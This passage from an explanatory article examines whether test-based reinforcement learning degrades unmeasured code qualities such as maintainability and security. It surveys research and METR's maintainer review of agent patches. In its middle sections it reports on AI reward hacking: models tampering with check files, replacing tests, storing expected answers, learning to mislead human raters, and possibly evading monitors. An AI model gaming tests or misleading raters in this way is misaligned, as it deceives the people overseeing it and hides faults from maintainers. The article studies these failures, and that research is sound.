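If six of eight parcel functions pass, each passing function gets an advantage (score) of +0.58 and each failing one gets −1.73. A passing function that uses the table of rates again gets the same advantage as one with the six copied branches. Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so a duplicated line in a passing function gets the same advantage as the formula that made the function correct. *RLPF* (2026), which proposes a reward for faster code, notes that most reinforcement learning for code also does not teach models to prefer the faster of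 two correct programs.

Quality can still change if a habit that affects it also affects the pass rate. Suppose half of the model's parcel functions use a table and half use copied branches, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake each time it writes the formula. A function with a table contains the formula once and passes 99 per cent of the time. A function with six copied branches contains it six times and passes about 94 per cent of the time. In a large group of answers, the functions with a table get an average advantage of about +0.13 and the others about −0.13, so training gradually favours the tidier design even though the reward doesn't measure tidiness.

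Rewarding passed tests can also reinforce bad habits. For example, a model might wrap its code in a broad error handler that returns a default value when anything goes wrong. If this makes a few more tests pass, training will make it more common, even though it hides faults from whoever maintains the code. If two designs pass equally often, the reward gives neither an advantage on average.

In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight would pass completely. Every answer in such a group has the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Once the model has mastered a task, training on that task therefore stops pushing it in either direction. But when only one answer in eight fails, the failing answer has an advantage of −2.65. Lambert describes this as a bias in the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives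 more weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or fails.

GRPO does not take into account how code looks, with the partial exception of length. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives a form of GRPO that divides each answer's contribution by its length. A failed answer of 200 tokens receives about −0.0087 per token, and one of 400 tokens receives half that. Longer failures therefore get a weaker push per token, and shorter passing answers get a stronger one. The length includes any reasoning before the code, so a longer answer need not contain longer code.

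### Rivals or complements

The proofs assume a trade-off between measured and unmeasured qualities, but they don't establish that one exists in code generation. If clean code is easier to get right, rewarding correctness could improve both correctness and cleanliness. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the optimal reward for passing tests would then be stronger.

Optimising for tests probably improves maintainability in some cases and harms it in others. The rate table is both easier to maintain and less likely to contain a copying mistake. An agent that works on a program for hours has to read and change its own earlier code, so a sensible structure may help it pass the final tests. But an agent can also save time by adding a special case instead of finding out how the existing code works. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality can also improve a related unmeasured one,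 but they argue that this only reduces the distortion as long as some unmeasured quality is not perfectly correlated with the measured ones.

The most relevant training result comes from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which trained copies of one model with different rewards and tested them on 270 programming problems held out of training. It also scored the copies on two measures of verification.

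| Training | Solved on first try | Verification precision | Accuracy on correct alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| GRPO, reward for correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| Added reward for verification | 40.7% | 38.4 | 72.0 |
| Added reward, with credit for individual tokens | 43.0% | 41.7 | 78.0 |

With a reward for correctness alone, the two verification scores rose slightly. Rewarding verification raised them much more, and the share of problems solved also rose, from 39.6 to 43.0 per cent. Verification and correctness therefore seem to be complements, though the gain is only about nine problems out of 270. Verification is also close to correctness, so maintainability could behave differently.

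DeepSeek found evidence for both views in one project. It first used reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from people, to train a model called R1-Zero to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For its next model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, also reports that starting from a small set of readable examples improved performance over R1-Zero. So readability and performance improved together when DeepSeek taught readability by example, but not when it rewarded readability directly. These results concern the text of the model's reasoning, and code might not follow the same pattern.

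Kadam's review covers techniques for improving qualities of code other than correctness, including prompts, tools and training. Among results that reported a gain in the targeted quality, correctness apparently also improved in somewhat less than half. It was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter, and nearly three in ten did not report it. These figures don't show how often the two inherently conflict, because researchers choose techniques they expect to work and may not publish failures.

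Comparisons between models are not much clearer. Kadam cites an analysis that found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of problems in its passing programs, but he treats it as weak evidence because it comes from Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis tools. In his own tests of thirteen current models, maintainability rose with capability, but more capable models differ from less capable ones in many ways besides their training on tests.

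The relationship between correctness and maintainability may depend on the difficulty of the task. A model can achieve both on an easy task, but on a hard one it may need all its capability just to produce a working program. The relationship could also differ between parts of maintainability. A simple structure may reduce mistakes, while documenting a decision for later readers probably does little to help the code pass the current tests.

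### Is there a budget?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses up some of the resource, because C rises with each one. Theorem 1 depends on this. If maintainability used none of the resource, lowering it would free nothing for the rewarded attributes, so the system would gain no reward by lowering it to its minimum.

The tidy version of the parcel function, which uses a table, takes fewer tokens to write than the version with six branches, so a token limit gives a model that knows both designs no reason to prefer the branches. Large repositories offer clearer examples of limits that could discourage tidy code. To avoid duplicating an existing function, an agent first has to search for it, and each search takes time and uses some of the model's limited context. If the agent has only a few steps left, searching could use steps it needs to fix a failed test.

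Training is also limited, including in the number of updates and the range of tasks. With a reward based on tests, all of that training might go towards improving correctness while maintainability stays the same. These limits would explain why maintainability did not improve, but they would not show that the model had lost any ability it had before.

Wang and Huang propose measuring λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. This would detect a model that writes careful code only under observation. It works less well when neglect has become a habit. A model that learned in training to copy branches may do so whether or not it is being evaluated, so the comparison would find no difference. That could look like a low λ, as though the model had absorbed the developers' goals, even though the test reward had completely shaped its behaviour.

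Wang and Huang also suggest testing whether a model's choices are consistent with maximising any fixed objective, by varying its token budget and the number of tokens each quality requires, then recording how it allocates them. This is possible in principle, but a token can be hard to assign to one quality because it can serve several at once. A good function name, for example, is part of the program, helps the reader, and may help the model avoid a mistake later. Wang and Huang leave these experiments to future work, so their argument remains theoretical.

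### Decay or lack of improvement

An unrewarded quality can fall short of what developers want without getting worse during training. Proposition 1 compares the trained model with an ideal division of effort, not with the model before training, so it can hold whether training raises or lowers the quality. In the worked example, maintainability ends at 2.0. Training would have lowered it from 3.2 if the untrained model had spent 10 units of effort on each quality, but raised it from 1.4 if the model had spent only 2 units on each.

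Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the end of optimisation with the start, but they assume that the system optimises its proxy completely. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, perhaps before further optimisation becomes harmful, though repeated training of newer models might bring it closer to that point.

GRPO has an optional penalty for moving too far from a fixed earlier version of the model, which guards against unwanted changes. The penalty would help preserve the earlier model's behaviour in general, including its good and bad coding habits. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations omit it, and *Rate or Fate?* sets it to zero in its training on Python tasks to study the effect of the reward alone. Without the penalty, nothing in the training method specifically protects a quality that the tests do not measure, although omitting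 it does not itself lower that quality.

Qualities the reward leaves out could still change by chance. In a small group, the passing answers might share an irrelevant habit, and training would reinforce it along with the correct logic. Over many varied tasks, these effects should partly cancel out. A model also uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so an update that improves correctness can change coding style in ways that are hard to predict.

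Reinforcement learning could have made R1-Zero's output less readable, or merely failed to improve it. DeepSeek traced the mixing of languages to the starting model, which had learned from text in several languages, chiefly English and Chinese, but training might still have made the mixing more common. To find out whether training makes code less maintainable or just fails to improve it, researchers would need to measure the code at several points during training, on tasks where the pass rate stays about the same. Otherwise the code might seem to get worse only because the model had begun to solve harder problems, which need longer and more complicated programs.

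## Training experiments with human ratings and with test rewards

Several research groups have trained a model on a proxy and then measured something the proxy missed. Most measured correctness, because a thorough set of tests kept out of training can show how much the model really improved. Only a few measured anything close to maintainability, which has no comparable set of tests.

### Training on what hurried raters check

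*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Earlier researchers had deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead, whereas Wen and colleagues tested whether models learn to do so when nobody intends it.

The experiments used two kinds of task. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a public collection of algorithm exercises. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

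For reading, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models in separate runs, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated how raters worked in a pilot study. The raters often relied on simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

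Real raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 raters who judged reading answers had three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
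|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of answers raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the rise in errors | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval went to incorrect answers. The row on wrong answers covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the difference there can't be explained by one model making more mistakes. With the first reward, raters on the reading task did worse than chance.

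The programming raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they did not put in less effort. The programming result is less firm than the reading results because it depends on only ten people and its p-value only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to be truly correct, which for programming meant passing the full set of tests. Those models got better at the tasks and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. So the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem.

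The programs also became harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small functions that each handle one part of a job) and higher cyclomatic complexity than the starting model's wrong programs. Raters who couldn't follow the logic wrote tests instead, and some wrong programs passed all three to five of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent. The raters' tests did not reveal that the trained model's program was wrong, but the starting model's mistake was easy to find because its program was laid out more clearly.

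The loss of readability was probably a side effect of training. Training could not have favored confusing code directly, because nobody read the programs during training and the two tests gave clear and tangled code the same reward. Tangled special cases may have been a quick way to pass two easy tests. The starting model had also just learned to copy reference solutions, so any further training might have moved it away from their style.

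The programming half of the study is therefore an experiment on test rewards as much as on ratings. It provides limited evidence about maintainability because the readability figures cover only wrong programs, and programmers mostly maintain code that works.

The later paper *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar gap with AI judges in place of people. A model trains on scores from one judge, which grades its answers in medicine and science against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Three leading models then assess the trained model's answers. Part of the gap arises because the training judge gives credit for criteria that an answer does not meet. But even strong judges using a rubric can favour answers that judges without the rubric rate worse overall. Better raters would not fix this second problem, because it comes from what the rubric leaves out.

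### Length and unstable ratings

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which came a year before Wen and colleagues' study, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from one surface cue, the length of an answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, grouped in bands of 20 tokens.

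On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, the reward hardly rose, and only 2 per cent of the total gain in reward was unrelated to length. That share was 27 per cent for general conversation and 53 per cent for technical questions from Stack Exchange. The technical questions are the closest to code, but their answers were already near the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

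Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent with the ordinary reward model.

The judges responded to more than length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens on average, compared with 118), but these won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The training also penalised answers for straying too far from what the starting model would write. Singhal and colleagues suspect that this penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Rewarding a crude cue can therefore improve quality somewhat, provided something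 else blocks the easiest ways of producing that cue.

The reward model had learned little besides a preference for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preferences so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. It is still unclear whether the same bias makes code longer. Kadam doesn't even know of a direct measurement of whether long-winded reasoning leads to long-winded code.

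The same person can also rate the same answer differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same content more than once in two public collections of ratings. In one collection, a person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a short greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Across that collection, two scores from the same rater differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges. The text was identical in 44 of those pairs, and the researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 the rater had no real opinion to report.

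Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' changes of mind don't average out over many ratings, as random ones would. In their second collection, where people scored how harmful requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The link between inconsistency and lower scores could be partly a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

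Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model or study code, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their finding does not undermine Wen and colleagues' result, because those raters were judging a matter of fact, but it matters more for maintainability. A rater who has to score the design of a short extract, without knowing what will happen to the code next, may have little more basis for a score than the person scoring the greeting.

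### Learning to exploit tests

Most experiments with test rewards study test exploitation, partly because researchers can establish exactly whether the model did the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple task in which a model has to combine a few numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the check. The training reward depends on whether the check reports success. A separate calculation, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

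Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to tamper with the files, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

They then added a common preliminary step, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples from a stronger one. They collected about 16,000 examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In about 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had passed by tampering, which it occasionally did when it couldn't find a solution. The models still almost never tampered after imitation, but once reinforcement learning began, several that had previously behaved well began tampering within 100 updates. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up tampering in 96 per cent of its answers.

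When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered examples before the imitation step and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. This is good evidence that the few bad examples started the tampering and reinforcement learning amplified it. But 1 per cent of bad examples is not enough for every model. Llama 3.1-8B, which is similar in size, saw the same examples and did not learn to tamper. In another experiment with three smaller models, raising the share of bad examples from 5 to 10 or 20 per cent made tampering start sooner.

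Training on the number puzzle also made the models exploit tests more often on other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the models could see up to three tests per task. An AI monitor judged that 3 per cent of the original Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions exploited those tests, for instance by storing the expected answers. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the figure was 38 per cent. The monitor's verdicts showed moderate to substantial agreement with human judgments.

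Choosing examples because they pass a check would also let through examples that neglect unmeasured qualities. Tampering appeared in about one example in 80, and untidy code that works is probably far more common. Developers could not remove untidy code with an exact calculation like the one in Countdown-Code, because none exists for maintainability.

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to exploit tests without any bad examples to learn from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) describes a coding environment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, could replace the tests with its own. Before training, it did this or tried to in about one answer in 1,000. After 200 updates, it passed this way 79 per cent of the time, and it found the loophole in every run.

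The study compares ways of preventing this, including penalizing answers in which a monitor detects exploitation and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is allowed and dropping the instruction afterwards. With the best of these methods, models performed about as well as models trained without a loophole and did not exploit the tests significantly more often. Results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors caused difficulties. A later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, focuses on monitors, since a model trained against one may learn to evade it. Maintainability would pose a more basic problem for monitors, because it is much harder to say when a function has too many copied branches than to detect that a test has been replaced.

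EleutherAI, an AI research group, had trouble training models to exploit weak checks. *Investigating reward hacking* describes its experiments with about 750 coding problems, whose automatic checks had 26 kinds of weakness between them. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on two Qwen 3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Exploitation grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked the model to look for weaknesses. Many of the apparent exploits were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the checks had missed.

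The group then trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 kinds of weakness and tested them on the 13 other kinds. When not prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25 per cent of the new problems. Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 per cent.

The loophole in the Qwen3-4B experiment was the same in every problem, so a model that found it once could use it everywhere. EleutherAI's model had to find many different weaknesses, some of them hard to find. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, and it fits EleutherAI's suspicion that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry reward hacking over from one problem to the next.

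Neither result applies directly to neglect. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, and exploits may be rare at first. Untidy working code isn't rare, so EleutherAI's difficulty is no reassurance that training won't strengthen it. The rapid spread of exploits doesn't show that copied branches would spread too, because an exploit gets more reward than an honest failure, while the two versions of the parcel function get the same reward.

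### The closest thing to a direct test

We lack a comparison of maintainability before and after training on tests alone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They mainly studied a reward that includes code quality, but they also trained models on tests alone to separate the effects of the reward's parts. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

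For maintainability, they ran the programs through MyPy, a static analyser for Python. It reports mismatched types, such as dividing text by a number, and missing type annotations, which state what kind of value a function takes and returns. A program counted as clean only if MyPy found nothing wrong. For security, they used their own detectors on one set of tasks about database queries and another covering a wider range of risks.

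The table gives their results for the starting models and for the models trained on tests alone. The last column shows the share of programs passing the tests that were also clean.

| Tasks and model size | Passed all tests | Clean | Clean, among programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability, 0.5 billion | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% | 25.5% → 30.0% |
| Maintainability, 3 billion | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% → 14.6% | 19.7% → 20.3% |
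| Maintainability, 7 billion | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 15.0% | 18.3% → 18.2% |
| Database security, 7 billion | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% | 90.9% → 4.1% |
| Wider security, 7 billion | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% | 36.7% → 36.7% |

The security of database queries fell sharply after training on tests. The starting model wrote safe code for 75 of 85 tasks, and the trained model did so for five. The two smaller models also ended below 10 per cent. A program can build a query by pasting a user's input into it, or by passing the input separately so that an attacker can't slip in commands. Both methods give the right result on harmless inputs. Pasting may have been slightly easier to get right, which would be enough for training to favour it. Training on tests can evidently remove a safe coding practice that the tests don't measure, but it doesn't always. On the wider set of security tasks,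 the largest model's working programs were as safe after training as before.

The maintainability results look quite different. Only the smallest model had a noticeable drop in clean programs, from 113 to 90 out of 519. If the two sets of programs are treated as separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time. Among programs that passed their tests, the share of clean ones rose slightly or stayed the same at every size. It fell only among programs that failed. This is a reason for caution about Wen and colleagues' readability figures, which come entirely from wrong programs. (The sets of passing programs are not quite comparable either, because the trained models solved more problems.)

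These results show no decline in the maintainability of working code, but MyPy measures only a small part of maintainability. Both versions of the parcel function lack type annotations, so MyPy would fail them both under the settings that Yao and colleagues used, and it would not detect the six copied branches. The starting models also rarely wrote code that passed MyPy, so their scores had little room to fall. In database security, by contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model started with a good habit that it could lose in training.

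Robeyns and Aitchison also trained a control model without a quality score, but their reviewers did not compare its code with the starting model's. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review looked for side effects by measuring any quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve. No published study seems to have trained a model on tests alone and then had experts judge, without knowing the source, whether its working code had become harder to maintain.

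### What the missing experiment would need

Researchers would need a starting model whose developers document that it was not trained with test rewards. Many current models had such training before their release, so more of it might change little, and the experiment would miss an effect that had already happened. The starting model should also write code in an ordinary style. Wen and colleagues' programming model had just learned to copy reference solutions, which makes a later drop in readability hard to interpret.

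One copy of the model would then train with test results as its only reward. Comparing its code with the starting model's would show any change, but not whether the test rewards caused it, because any further training can shift a model's style. A second copy should therefore train on the same tasks, with the same number of updates and the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, but with random rewards, which still update the model without favouring any kind of answer. If only the first copy's code got worse, the test rewards would be the likely cause.

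The tasks must be complex enough for solutions to differ in design quality. Robeyns and Aitchison found that the problems in MBPP, HumanEval and APPS were too simple for quality measures to distinguish between solutions, and therefore generated 200 of their own, which involved concerns such as error handling and passwords. These are still small programs, so researchers would need tasks in larger code bases to test whether a model duplicates functions that already exist elsewhere.

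Experts would compare pairs of programs, one from the starting model and one from a trained copy, without knowing which was which. Both programs should solve the same task and pass a large set of tests that neither model trained on. This keeps differences in correctness or difficulty out of the comparison, but the result would apply only to tasks the starting model could already solve. Removing the comments from half of the pairs would show how much comments influenced the experts' judgments.

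If experts preferred the starting model's code 60 per cent of the time, about 200 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. Developers in Liu and colleagues' study of code preferences needed 7.8 minutes per choice, so having three experts judge each pair would take about 78 hours in total. Judging design properly would probably take longer. If all 200 pairs came from one training run, that run could be unusual. Runs varied so much in the Qwen3-4B comparison that researchers would need several of each kind and would have to count each run, rather than each pair, as one observation.

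These experiments don't require a large laboratory. Yao and colleagues used about 2,000 training problems for maintainability and models of at most 7 billion parameters. But results from models this small might not hold for the much larger ones people use for real projects. The companies that develop those larger models could run a more relevant version on copies saved before and after training with test rewards, provided they used no other reward in between.

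## Maintainers' reviews of code that passed its tests

Maintainers' reviews provide less direct evidence than that experiment would. Maintainers reviewed code that trained models had written and that had passed its tests, and they would have declined to merge much of it as written.

### METR's review

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four programmers who maintain open-source projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). All three projects supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 code repositories. An AI agent gets an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). An automated grader then runs tests on the patch.

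The four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude had written them, and all but 31 had passed the tests. METR took the patches from runs that Epoch AI, another research group, had already made, and deleted leftover debugging files so that the maintainers wouldn't mark the agents down for them.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, to keep the reviews close to real ones, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They might still have guessed, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style. They either approved each patch or requested changes, giving their main reason if they requested changes, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, except that they should ignore missing tests because the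 agents had no instructions to write proper ones, and this exception helped the agents.

Such decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged for these issues. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. They thought most of the others were close to mergeable, rating about 85 per cent of all 47 as at least 80 per cent of the way there.

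### How large the gap is

METR treats 68 per cent as full marks and divides each model's result by it:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{raw merge rate}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 per cent of the issues, the model's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent. The test pass rate needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

Across the five models, the merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The adjustment therefore raised the average merge rate by 10.7 points. Since it divides the merge rate by 0.68, the average before the adjustment must have been about 22.7 per cent.

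| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

By these averages, maintainers would have merged about 39 per cent of the patches that passed, or 58 per cent after the adjustment. METR summarises the result as roughly half not being merged even after the adjustment, which is slightly more than the 42 per cent the averages imply.

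The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also depends on a sample of only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, still substantial at either end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

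METR reports in an appendix that the gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure could reflect strict project standards or one strict reviewer. Seeing several patches for the same issue did not make the maintainers noticeably stricter or more lenient.

Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5), a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for significance. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

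### Faulty code and poor code

Tests can pass an incorrect program, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative. A program that works but is badly designed is neither, because the tests were only meant to check what the program does.

METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it did not properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance if it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Patches in the first two groups are false positives that more thorough tests could in principle have caught. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

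The gap of 24.2 points is therefore partly due to incomplete tests, and only the rest concerns qualities that tests don't cover. But the number of patches refused for poor quality understates how much of the code was poor, because METR sorted each refused patch by its main reason, and a patch that was both faulty and badly written counts only as faulty.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 was only slightly more successful with maintainers than 3.7 Sonnet. On many of the issues where it improved, 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests and Opus 4 passed them with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

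METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
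| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizons are rough estimates, because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Still, the last three models passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, but maintainers rated their work quite differently. Pass rates alone would hardly have distinguished GPT-5 from Sonnet 4.5.

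Code quality also rose from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 while the pass rate barely moved. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about test rewards, that each new model writes worse code than the last. The results don't show what Anthropic changed, which might have been rewarding quality directly, using better examples, or something else that improved quality as a side effect.

### One attempt, without feedback

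The agents had one attempt at each issue. Human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the 47 human patches were the versions that maintainers eventually merged. METR did not collect people's first drafts, which might also have done badly.

METR expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards, and it doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge. If better prompts would help, the models already had much of the skill and didn't use it by default. A model whose training never rewarded the extra care would be expected to behave this way, but so would a capable newcomer who hasn't been told how a project does things.

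The setting was also artificial in that the projects' automated checks were unavailable, the issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had merged years before. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has said that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would soon disappear. Such progress would make today's agents' work acceptable by last year's standard, but it would not necessarily close the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, because the pass rate would rise too.

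METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) reported a starker result on harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests written by maintainers on 38 per cent of the tasks, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed some of its pull requests by hand and judged none of them ready to merge as they stood. The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects.

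The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. A change of 17 lines leaves little room for bad design. The gap may well widen as tasks get larger, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show this.

### A benchmark for mergeable code

Human review is slow, and METR's maintainers judged each patch only once. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to write down maintainers' standards so that a computer can apply them repeatedly. The team works at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 repositories that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

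An agent gets a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing and style. The grading covers six aspects of its patch:

| Aspect | What the grader checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | The patch solves the problem | Tests, which a language model sometimes adapts to the names or wording in the patch |
| Regression safety | Existing features still work | A command that must finish without an error |
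| Mechanical cleanliness | The project builds and passes its style checks | A command that must finish without an error |
| Test correctness | The agent's own tests detect the original problem | Running them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines changed, sometimes with a language model's verdict |
| Code quality | The patch follows the project's conventions, has a sound design and is readable | An LLM judge (a language model that grades the patch against a written criterion) |

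The maintainer who creates a task labels each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A maintainer would refuse a patch that fails a blocker, for example because it has a bug, slow code or an unrelated change. Non-blockers usually concern style, type safety or readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three attempts miss a blocker and score zero, and the other two meet every blocker and score 90 and 80 per cent. The average score is 34 per cent, although 40 per cent of the attempts would be good enough to merge, so the average can be lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would accept. Readers also can't tell from a low score how much of the trouble was poor quality, because a missed blocker can be an ordinary bug.

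Such criteria need a lot of checking. The developer who creates a task tries to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then tries to write a valid solution that the criteria reject. The developer also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher then check the task.

### The same warning, printed two ways

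One published task comes from jsonschema, a project in C++. The agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages, and then use it for every warning in the code. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, but Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's leading model in the comparison, consistently sent only the first line through it. With the messages replaced by shorter invented ones, the difference looks like this:

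```cpp
// What the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
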